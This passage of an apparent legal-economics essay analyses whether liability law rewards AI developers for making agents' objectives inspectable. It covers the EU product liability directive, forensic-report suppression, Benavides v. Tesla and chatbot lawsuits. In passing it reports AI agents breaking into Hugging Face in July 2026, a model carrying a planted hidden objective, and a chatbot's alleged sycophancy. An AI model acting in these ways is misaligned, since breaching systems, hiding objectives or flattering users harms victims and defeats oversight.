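Something similar seems to happen in cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence, and that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. It predicts that behavior will be no better with AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) predicts that developers will suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep those records and opens the records to outside scrutiny.

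A negligence rule can also make the incentive to learn about risk too strong, an argument Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute to Kaplow and Shavell. An injurer that learns about its risk and then takes due care is not liable for any remaining harm, so the information can be worth more to the injurer than to society. For AI this seems the lesser worry, since the effect depends on courts reliably recognising due care.

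In a passage that Bajtelsmit and Thistle quote, Kaplow and Shavell argue that a court's accuracy about harm cannot influence injurers who could not have known the harm when they made their decisions. An exact post-incident audit therefore does little to prevent the first accident if the developer could not have anticipated its findings. A developer can inspect a readable objective before release, when changing it can still prevent that accident.

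Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance and find that it can remove a developer's incentive to learn about its system's risks, even under strict liability. An uninformed developer can buy full cover at a price that reflects the average risk. If it investigates, it may discover that its system is unusually dangerous and face a higher bill. A risk-averse developer will decline even free information if it dislikes the uncertainty about its bill more than it values the savings from better-chosen care. In the model, insurers can make information valuable again by charging the same premium whatever the developer finds and refunding the cost of the extra care that a dangerous system needs.

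This result requires risk aversion, so it applies better to a start-up than to a large AI company. But Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average cost and not how much it varies.

### Whether careful developers would use inspectability as a signal

Inspectability can help a careful developer show courts, customers and insurers that it is careful. Its word alone proves little, because a careless developer can make the same claim. A signal is convincing only if it costs careless developers more than careful ones, and inspectability meets that condition in the negligence example. It is worth $2.4 million a year to the careful developer and costs the careless one $5.6 million. If the performance penalty is below $2.4 million, only the careful developer would adopt an inspectable design.

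Others could then infer from a developer's choice of design whether it had been careful. Suppose courts begin to suspect developers of opaque systems, and the chance of finding them at fault rises from 20% to 40%. Inspectability is then worth $6.4 million to the careful developer but still costs the careless one $1.6 million. Once the chance passes 48%, even careless developers save money by switching to inspectable designs. The choice of design then no longer shows who was careful, but every system's objectives are readable.

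*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces liability exposure for responsible developers. The same transparency would increase exposure for irresponsible ones. *Operational Agency* likewise argues that a developer could use a profile showing that it designed its system responsibly as evidence that it met its duty of care. Both papers make a plausible case that careful developers would benefit, but neither measures whether AI developers choose designs for this reason.

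A published audit is a weaker signal than an inspectable system, because a developer can commission an audit privately and release it only if the result is flattering. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that when sellers can choose whether to disclose, too much is spent on information, and that mandatory disclosure by sellers is desirable. A developer that ships an inspectable system has less choice about what to disclose, since an investigator with access will later read whatever the objective contains.

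That also makes the signal risky for a developer that is unsure of its own record. It gains $2.4 million if an investigator would judge it careful and loses $5.6 million otherwise, so it must be at least 70% confident of being judged careful to break even on average. Many companies that ship new agents every few months may not be that sure.

If inspectable designs performed much worse than opaque ones, a developer's choice of design would no longer signal how careful it is. If the inspectable design cost $10 million a year in lost sales, the careful developer in the example would keep its opaque design unless courts found opaque developers at fault more than 58% of the time. Most opaque systems might then come from careful companies, and a court would be wrong to infer carelessness from the choice.

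### When several parties can prevent the accident

The hotel can also prevent fires by checking orders before it pays for them. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule for accidents that both the maker and the user of a robot could have done more to prevent. Operators and victims are liable for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer is liable for the rest, even if it was careful. They expect this "manufacturer residual liability" to encourage research into safer robots and to lower the price of those robots until they drive unsafe ones out of the market. A related working paper, *Liability for Robots*, treats the adoption of safer technology as a separate aim from its invention. The distinction matters here because inspectable agents already exist in commerce, and the open question is whether more developers will adopt them.

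The rule rewards a manufacturer for preventing accidents and also for proving that the operator was careless. Suppose the accident numbers are the same as before and the hotels were negligent in half of all accidents. The developer can prove this negligence in 20% of those cases with an opaque design and in 80% with a readable list that records who changed it. It then expects to pay $18 million with the opaque design and $9.6 million with the inspectable one. The gain of $8.4 million is more than twice the gain under strict liability.

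But $4.4 million of that gain comes from the hotels, which now pay for carelessness that used to go unproved. Hotels that notice this, as they probably would, will pay less for the software or ask the developer to promise compensation, and either would return part of the gain to them. The developer is more likely to keep the $4 million from preventing accidents, since nobody else has to pay for it.

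Some parties may escape liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's framework to the many companies behind an agent, and warns that any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in prevention. In its example, a human supervisor is exposed for approving the last step, but the designer of the memory or retrieval layer that caused the error is not. Similarly, if the employee who clicked "approve" is held liable for the heaters and the company that built the shortlisting network is not, that company has no reason to make the network readable.

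In medicine, the doctor who relies on an AI system is often the one exposed to liability. *Explainability matters* (2025) models a doctor who can either always follow the system's advice or assess each case independently. A doctor who always follows the advice is liable whenever it is wrong, while one who assesses cases independently is liable for missing the system's errors and for overruling it when it was right. How well the doctor assesses cases depends on the doctor's diligence, k, and the system's explainability, E, both measured from 0 to 1.

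For a system that is right 70% of the time, the two strategies carry equal expected liability when

k = (1 − 0.7E) / (1 − 0.4E)

With a fully explainable system, a doctor whose diligence exceeds 0.5 faces less liability by assessing cases independently than by always agreeing with the system. The threshold rises to about 0.81 when explainability is 0.5, and to about 0.93 when it is 0.2. A doctor who uses a very opaque system therefore has to be almost perfectly diligent before independent assessment is legally safer.

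In this model, explainability means how well a doctor can understand the system's advice. An editable objective would not guarantee that understanding, but its benefits would be divided similarly. The doctor's liability falls, while the manufacturer gains only if hospitals will pay more for a system their doctors can safely question, or if the manufacturer would otherwise have to pay when doctors misread the advice.

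## Who must prove what, and whether records help or hurt their maker

A careless developer benefits from opacity when its victims have to prove fault, and shifting the burden of proof can reverse that. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will shift part of that burden in the European Union. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product however customers receive it, including as an online service, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Agents already in use can also come under the directive, because an update or continued learning that substantially modifies a product makes it a new one.

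Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is hard if the defect lies in learned parameters that only the developer can examine. To make proof easier, the directive adds a duty to disclose evidence and several presumptions.

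### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The manufacturer must then hand over the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts have to protect trade secrets, and they can require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in an easily understood form. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), disclosure includes new documents that the manufacturer creates by compiling or classifying what it already has. The recitals don't mention new experiments, so it is unclear whether a court could order a developer to rerun its model.

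Article 10 deals with the burden of proof. It creates a presumption of defectiveness, under which the court treats the product as defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This includes a product that lacks logging the law requires.
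- An obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

These presumptions reward good logs and cooperation with the court but ignore inspectability, since an opaque system can satisfy all three conditions.

A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely but, despite the disclosure of evidence, faces excessive difficulties in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant doesn't have to explain why the system is so hard to understand. The manufacturer can dispute that the difficulty is excessive and can rebut the presumption.

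The recital says that this stops short of reversing the burden of proof, because the claimant still has to show likelihood. The directive doesn't put a number on "likely", but suppose a court normally wants to be 90% sure of a defect and reads "likely" as more than 50%. A claimant whose evidence makes a defect 60% probable would ordinarily lose, but now wins unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. A claimant who reaches only 40% loses either way. Opacity therefore still protects a developer whose system leaves too little evidence to show that a defect is likely.

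### The heater claim with each design

Suppose the hotel is in Copenhagen and its purchasing agent went on sale in 2027. The burned guest can sue the agent's developer, although a claim against the heater's manufacturer or importer would be simpler. The guest can collect the full amount from any liable company. The guest argues that a purchasing agent should not buy electrical equipment without a safety certificate. A court might not agree that the public is entitled to expect this of purchasing software. If it does, the claim proceeds as follows.

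| Step | Inspectable agent | Opaque agent |
|---|---|---|
| Make the claim plausible | Order log and the uncertified heater | The same |
| Obtain disclosure | Scoring list, record of edits, logs | Logs, test results and training records, none of which states the objective |
| Show the defect | The list gives certification 10 points out of 100 | Evidence of other unsafe purchases, then the presumption |
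| Rebut | Show that the list did not determine the order | Show through reruns that the agent reliably buys certified heaters |

The developer of the inspectable agent loses quickly because of its own document. The developer of the opaque agent has a better chance, but the guest may find that the agent also bought uncertified kettles and lamps for other hotels. That would make a defect likely, and the developer would then have to show otherwise. It could do so without identifying the agent's objective, perhaps by rerunning the order a thousand times and showing that the agent chose certified heaters in nearly every run. If the reruns went badly, this developer would also lose, after paying for a longer case. The directive therefore removes much, but not all, of what a careless developer gains from opacity.

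A readable list helps a careful developer in some cases but not others. Suppose the list made certification a hard limit, and a network that reads photographs mistook a logo for a certificate. In a negligence case, the list would help show that the developer had taken care. Under the directive, it doesn't clear the developer, who is liable for the whole product, including the network. The list is more useful if the agent worked properly and an employee overrode its choice. The record would show this directly, while the developer of an opaque agent would have to infer from tests what the agent would have bought.

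A record showing that the hotel had set certification at 10 points would do little to help the developer defend against the guest's claim. A third party's conduct doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, so the developer would have to pay the guest and then try to recover money from the hotel under national law. The directive also treats modifications that a manufacturer authorises as within the manufacturer's control. A developer that invites customers to edit the objective may therefore be liable for the changes they make. Making the objective editable, rather than only readable, creates this legal risk, which the developer could reduce by locking the safety limits.

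Long liability periods favour inspectable designs. Claimants can sue up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to emerge. A scoring list from 2027 will still be legible in 2037, but to rerun an opaque agent from 2027, the developer would need the old weights, the software that ran them and a copy of the web page. The recitals also allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. One lost case could therefore decide claims from other hotels, which gives both developers a reason to correct the fault quickly, and a list makes that easier.

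### Where the reward weakens

A developer can disclose everything it has, including a readable objective, and still face the presumption if other parts of the system make the case too difficult to prove. Most inspectable agents contain learned components, and the recital mentions machine learning without distinguishing between designs. A court might therefore treat the hotel agent as a complex AI system despite its list. An inspectable design helps only as far as it makes the particular defect easier to prove or disprove, so the benefit of making a system partly inspectable is uncertain.

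The development-risk defence could favour opaque designs. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. The developer of an inspectable agent can't use the defence for a weight that anyone can read, while the developer of an opaque agent might argue that no existing method could have found the fault in its parameters.

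A developer can discover a defect through behaviour without reading the objective, which weakens that argument. A claimant could cite the position experiments with shopping agents, or the auditors who found a planted objective, as evidence that a hidden fault was discoverable. The relevant period also continues while the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to update it. A developer that still updates its agent may therefore lose the defence if new interpretability tools could reveal the fault a year after launch. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and courts will have to reconcile this with the defence. The defence probably fits best where a fault appears only in rare conditions that testing would almost never reproduce.

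Whether a developer can escape liability by showing that its system was too opaque for anyone to find the defect also depends on the country, since member states may restrict this defence. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that have kept it, including Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, sometimes with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft law leaves it out, so developers could not use it there.

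### Whose losses count

Under the directive, only natural persons can receive compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, or any data used for professional purposes. Pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves create liability. The guest can claim for burns and a ruined suitcase, but the hotel chain can't claim for its damaged room, lost bookings or the price of 400 useless heaters.

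The directive excludes much of the harm that commercial agents do. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it covers harm to people, not lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear its financial AI agent's losses. Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in either, because Hugging Face is a company. Victims of such losses rely on contracts and on each country's ordinary law of fault, without the directive's presumptions. A developer whose agents mostly make or lose money for businesses therefore gains little under the directive from an inspectable design.

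Where the directive does apply, some claimants will be better equipped than an injured hotel guest. Anyone who takes over the victim's rights can also bring the claim, which would include an insurer that has paid the medical bills. An insurer can spread the cost of a technical expert across many claims, so developers may face more thorough investigations than an individual could afford. Manufacturers can't avoid these claims through their terms of service, because the directive forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability toward the injured person.

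### Late national laws and the withdrawn AI directive

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will miss that deadline or only just meet it. As of August, Covington counted three countries with adopted laws (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and eight with published bills. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Because the directive doesn't apply directly, an Austrian victim will have to rely on the old national law until parliament acts.

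The drafts also differ on what evidence courts can order. Denmark's would expressly let courts order a defendant to produce new documents that organise existing information. Finland's would limit orders to existing evidence and rule out fines to enforce them. A Danish court could therefore require the developer of an opaque system to compile its scattered test results in a form the guest's lawyer can use, while a Finnish court would have less power to do so. But Finland also denies that developer the development-risk defence, so neither country is clearly better for selling such a system. The *PLD implementation tracker*, which follows the national bills, describes the disclosure duties and presumptions as particularly challenging for German law.

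In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims, which the product liability directive leaves out. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. Both businesses and consumers could have used it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

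The July 2026 incidents revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties backing the Commission's president at a European Parliament debate on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable, and wanted the law to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had taken a similar position the week before.

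The division doesn't follow party lines exactly. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute counted Axel Voss, a centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law. For inspectability, the content of any new act would matter more than whether one passed. An act that only made developers pay for more kinds of harm would reward every measure that prevents accidents. One that also brought back disclosure and presumptions for business losses would weaken the protection that opacity gives in the disputes most likely to involve purchasing agents.

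### Reports that nobody writes

Companies can disclose only records that exist, and American companies have learned not to write some findings down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a study of what happens after hackers break into a company. Participants were uncomfortable with recordings, so at least two of the three researchers attended each interview and one took notes. The researchers then asked participants to check that a summary matched what they had meant.

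In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications for the purpose of legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared because someone expects a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have an outside law firm direct these investigations, hoping to keep the findings out of court.

Capital One tried this in 2019, after a breach exposed the data of 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report on what had failed and how to correct it went to Capital One's lawyers, its board and some technical staff. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the company had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without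 the litigation. The court also noted that Capital One had an agreement with Mandiant before the breach, and that technical and management employees had received the report, so sharing it with people who could act on it had made it harder to protect.

Many lawyers responded by asking investigators to write less. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged a final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that fewer than 5% of cases had a formal report, "because in such a report we would have to document all the screw ups."

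Lawyers were less willing to ask for a report if the company's security had been poor or a lawsuit was likely, and more willing if its security had been good. Some also kept recommendations out of the reports that were written. One lawyer said that if investigators suggest nine improvements and the client makes three, the other six become evidence after the next attack. Investigators replied that spoken advice gets lost when employees leave, and that some advice, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block, is useless unless it is written down.

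The researchers acknowledge that these interviews can't establish how common the practice is across all companies. They approached the law firms that insurers use most, and lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to oppose written reports. But the study shows that experienced professionals regard the practice as normal and can explain what it protects.

Trout's distinction between reducing harm and reducing liability applies here, because investigating without writing a report can reduce liability while making further harm more likely.

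For AI, the practice favours opaque designs. After the heater fire, an investigator has to work out an opaque agent's objective, and a lawyer can decide whether anyone writes it down. The inspectable agent's objective is already in a file. Privilege protects communications about facts, not the facts themselves, so showing the file to a lawyer doesn't make it confidential. Schwarcz and colleagues found that courts rarely protect technical documents written before a breach, such as routine security audits. A scoring list that the developer wrote to run its product would be even less likely to be protected.

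The pre-breach evidence is also somewhat encouraging. Most interviewees thought companies would keep testing their security despite the legal risk, because they gain much more from preventing attacks than from having fewer documents in court. Still, some lawyers toned down the security assessments or withheld very negative ones from the client. Developers might likewise keep objectives readable because this helps with debugging and sales, while their lawyers discourage comments in the file about known risks.

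The EU directive only partly counters this. It tells courts to respect legal privilege, and a developer cannot disclose a report that nobody wrote. But a claimant with no findings to draw on can argue more convincingly that the defect is excessively difficult to prove. If the claimant can still show that a defect is likely, the developer has to rebut a presumption of defect without the investigation it avoided. In an American court, the missing evidence normally hurts the claimant.

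### Rules that protect evidence, repairs and investigations

American courts punish the loss of existing records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit, because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to make up for the harm. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the court can tell the jury to presume the information was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it.

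The rule against destroying evidence protects an inspectable agent's list and edit history, and should also discourage the developer of an opaque agent from deleting the model version involved in an accident. But it doesn't require anyone to create a record, so it punishes a company that deletes a readable objective but not one that never worked out what its agent was pursuing.

The rule on later repairs, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, helps the developer of an inspectable agent more. If the developer makes certification mandatory the day after the fire, the guest can't use that change to prove negligence or a design defect. Without this protection, an easily edited list could be a legal disadvantage, since every correction would look like an admission of fault. The guest can still use the change for other purposes, such as showing that a safer setting was feasible if the developer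 denies it. The guest can also use the original list as evidence. The rule protects only repairs made after the injury in the case. If the developer updates the list at one hotel but forgets another, a guest burned later at the second hotel can cite the earlier repair.

Courts have often held that an investigation into an accident isn't a repair, so the report may be used as evidence even if the correction it led to is protected. This gives lawyers another reason to prefer spoken findings. The EU directive protects repairs less firmly. Under it, supplying an update doesn't by itself make the previous version defective, but courts may take recalls and other safety interventions into account.

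Aviation offers a way to protect the investigation as well. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents in the United States, and federal law forbids the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers can help the board reach a conclusion without giving the claimant's lawyer an official finding against them. The rule doesn't cover the factual reports of the board's investigators, so the facts are not secret.

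An AI investigation board with the same rule would probably produce better explanations of accidents, but it would favor the opaque design. The guest could use the hotel agent's scoring list in court because it is a fact, but not the opaque agent's objective, because that would be a conclusion in the board's report. Copying the aviation rule unchanged would therefore make it safer to study opaque systems while leaving developers of inspectable ones as exposed to liability as before.

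Schwarcz and colleagues propose a different arrangement for cyberattacks. Investigation materials would be confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. For AI, the required disclosures could include the developer's best account of what the system was pursuing and the tests supporting that account. Developers of opaque systems would have to investigate to produce this information, while developers of inspectable systems could read it from a file. This would reward inspectability if the duty were specific enough to prevent companies from answering that the cause remains unknown.

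### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A Tesla case shows how much a record can matter to a jury, and how expensive losing that record can be. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

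Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. When the police and later the families' lawyers asked for the data, they didn't get it. A Tesla technician told the police investigator that the data was corrupted, and the company said it did not have the snapshot. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy on its servers, though the company later said in court that the data had been there all along.

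In 2024 the lawyers retrieved the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Working from a forensic copy, within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path through the parked SUV.

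Tesla's lawyer said this evidence proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the families' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company faced $243 million in compensatory and punitive damages. The judge, Beth Bloom, did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to repay what the families had spent to retrieve it.

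It is impossible to say how much the data, the dispute over it, and other evidence, such as Tesla's marketing, each contributed to the verdict. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant in its request for a new trial, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant impact. If so, Tesla would have done better to produce the snapshot early, when it could have used the data as evidence against the driver.

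The snapshot recorded what the car had detected and where it planned to go. That was enough for the jury to decide the case, even though the snapshot did not reveal an objective that anyone could read or edit. An opaque hotel agent could keep the same kind of record, so the verdict gives a developer a reason to keep good logs and produce them promptly, but little reason to pay for a readable objective as well.

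The verdict is not final. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set it aside, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026. Business groups argue that the verdict expands product liability into a duty to adopt non-standard features and that the punitive damages are excessive, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). An insurers' trade association joined the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed in support of Tesla. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, but Electrek notes that its sponsor can file it again.

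greentheonly says that Tesla has tightened access to crash data and that he could not recover it from a similar accident today. A claimant would then need Tesla's cooperation or a court order to get it. Under the EU directive, if a manufacturer failed to disclose such data after a court ordered it to, the court would presume the product defective, even if nobody could prove the failure was intentional.

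## Whether an uninspectable design can itself make its developer liable

A claimant who cannot find out what an opaque agent was pursuing might argue that the opacity is itself a defect. The burned guest, for example, could argue that a purchasing agent is defective if nobody can read its objective. If American courts agreed, developers of opaque systems would face this claim after almost any accident, and an inspectable design would protect against it.

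### Two tests for a defective design

American courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A hotel manager probably doesn't expect purchasing software to order uncertified heaters, and the guest can argue this without knowing why the agent ordered them, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent can be inspected. The test may not apply to AI agents at all, because in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) the California Supreme Court limited it to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience.

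Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing the product with a safer version. The best-known form of this test is in section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which many courts follow although it doesn't bind them. A design is defective under section 2(b) if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and if leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative doesn't have to be on the market yet. The claimant doesn't have to build a prototype, but usually needs an expert to show that the alternative was feasible. The court also considers the alternative's likely cost and performance.

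States differ on who must prove this. Section 2(b) puts the burden on the claimant. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the claimant must show only that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that manufacturers hold most of the evidence about feasible alternatives. The California rule applies to inspectable and opaque products alike, so a developer that gave fire safety ten points out of a hundred would probably still lose. A developer with a sensible list would find the burden easier to meet.

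### An inspectable agent as the reasonable alternative

Suppose the hotel is in a state that follows section 2(b) and its agent is the opaque one. The guest's lawyer could first point out that agents with written goals were already on sale, such as the negotiating software that Pactum supplied to Walmart. An expert could testify that anyone who opened such an agent's file before the first order would have seen how little certification counted. Correcting the weight would have taken a minute and protected every hotel at once. The developer instead sold a network whose priorities neither it nor its customers could read, after researchers had published experiments in which shopping agents chose products by their position on the page. The lawyer could then argue that the developer could foresee a dangerous purchase and rejected a known way of preventing it.

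The developer's best reply is to dispute causation by arguing that an inspectable design would not have prevented the injury. An alternative design helps the guest's case only if it would have prevented this injury or made it less severe, and being able to audit an agent after a fire doesn't prevent that fire. The guest has to show that inspection would have revealed the fault earlier and that someone would have acted on it. The inspectable agent in the original story bought the same 400 heaters because its developer had written a bad list and nobody changed it.

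Suppose it is 80% likely that the fault would have appeared in a readable objective rather than a learned component, 80% likely that someone would then have read the objective before the order, and 80% likely that the reader would have corrected it. The chance of all three is 51%, which barely meets the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. If each step is 75% likely, the chance is 42% and the claim fails. Juries don't multiply probabilities like this, but a claim that depends on several uncertain steps is weaker than any one of them.

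The guest could propose a more specific alternative, an agent that treats certification as a hard limit. Causation would then be easy to prove, because that agent would have rejected the heaters. But the developer of an opaque agent can add such a limit without changing the network. A few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the payment system could block the purchase of any electrical product without a valid certificate. A good lawyer would rather propose this filter than a new architecture, because it is inexpensive, plainly feasible, and easy for a jury to understand.

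The performance penalty also counts in the developer's favour. In the earlier example, the inspectable design prevented $4 million of harm a year. A jury could find it a reasonable alternative if it cost the developer and its customers $3 million a year in worse purchases, but not if it cost them $10 million. If the filter prevented the same accidents for $100,000 a year, the inspectable design would look like poor value even with a modest penalty. The risk-utility test therefore gives developers more reason to put readable limits around an opaque system than to make its objective readable.

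A later victim would have a better case. Suppose the developer of the opaque agent is still looking for the cause two months after the first fire, when a heater burns a second guest. With a readable list, the developer could have corrected the weight in time to prevent the second fire. It could answer that it might have prevented the fire more simply by suspending purchases of electrical goods, but that would come close to admitting negligence.

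### Tugs without radios

The developer might also point out that most of its competitors sell opaque agents. American courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In 1928, two coal barges towed by the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper sank in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed forecasts that would have sent a careful captain into shelter. Only one company on the coast regularly equipped its tugs with receivers. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

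A radio receiver, like a readable objective, prevents harm only if someone acts on the warning it gives. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court could work out what a careful captain would have done after hearing the forecast. The guest would need comparable evidence, for instance that developers of inspectable agents routinely review their lists and catch faults of this kind.

The main difference from *The T.J. Hooper* is that a radio receiver was cheap and didn't slow the tug down, whereas an inspectable agent may perform worse on every order. Under that precedent, a developer can't defeat a claim merely by showing that nobody else builds inspectable agents, but a court can still consider the performance penalty. The precedent would help claimants most if inspectable agents became nearly as good as opaque ones and the industry still didn't adopt them.

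### Whether courts treat AI software as a product

The guest can use the design-defect tests only if the agent is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who she alleged had become addicted to the app, died by suicide. The company relied on the prevailing theory that software is not a product (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, rejected that argument in May 2025 and refused to dismiss the strict-liability claim for a design defect. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she treated the app as a product only if the alleged defect lies in its design, not in the ideas or expression it contains.

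Under that reasoning, the hotel's agent would probably count as a product, because how it ranks offers is part of its design and an order for heaters expresses very little. Its lack of a readable objective would also be part of the design, so Conway's limit wouldn't block a claim based on that lack.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places *Garcia* in a wider trend of courts looking past the label "service", first in suits over addictive social media and then in suits over AI. But the decision concerned only whether the case could proceed, and it doesn't bind other courts. The court also refused to let the company appeal early. According to scenarica's *The Warning Label*, the case then settled, along with others in four states, before an appeals court could review the ruling. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so people who sue it successfully may still struggle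 to collect.

Plaintiffs are pleading both strict product liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges design defect under both theories, which gives Lines a fallback if the strict liability claim fails. Florida's attorney general also combined the two, along with public nuisance, in a suit over ChatGPT that month, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports.

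California's courts may provide more guidance, since they have consolidated a group of product liability suits over ChatGPT. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market without adequate safety testing, and they criticise its "sycophantic design" and lack of safety features. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let a suit continue on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. That ruling is of limited use here, because The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a dispute about whether a parallel suit in state court should end the federal one, not about whether ChatGPT is a product.

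A jury can read a chatbot's conversations and decide whether it flatters users too much, without learning what objective produced the flattery. So although treating AI software as a product exposes developers to more design claims, it doesn't by itself make opacity a defect.

### The 2026 suits over autonomous agents

Product liability is a poor fit for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face because it applies to products that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was still testing the models involved. The plaintiffs have turned to other laws.

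Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

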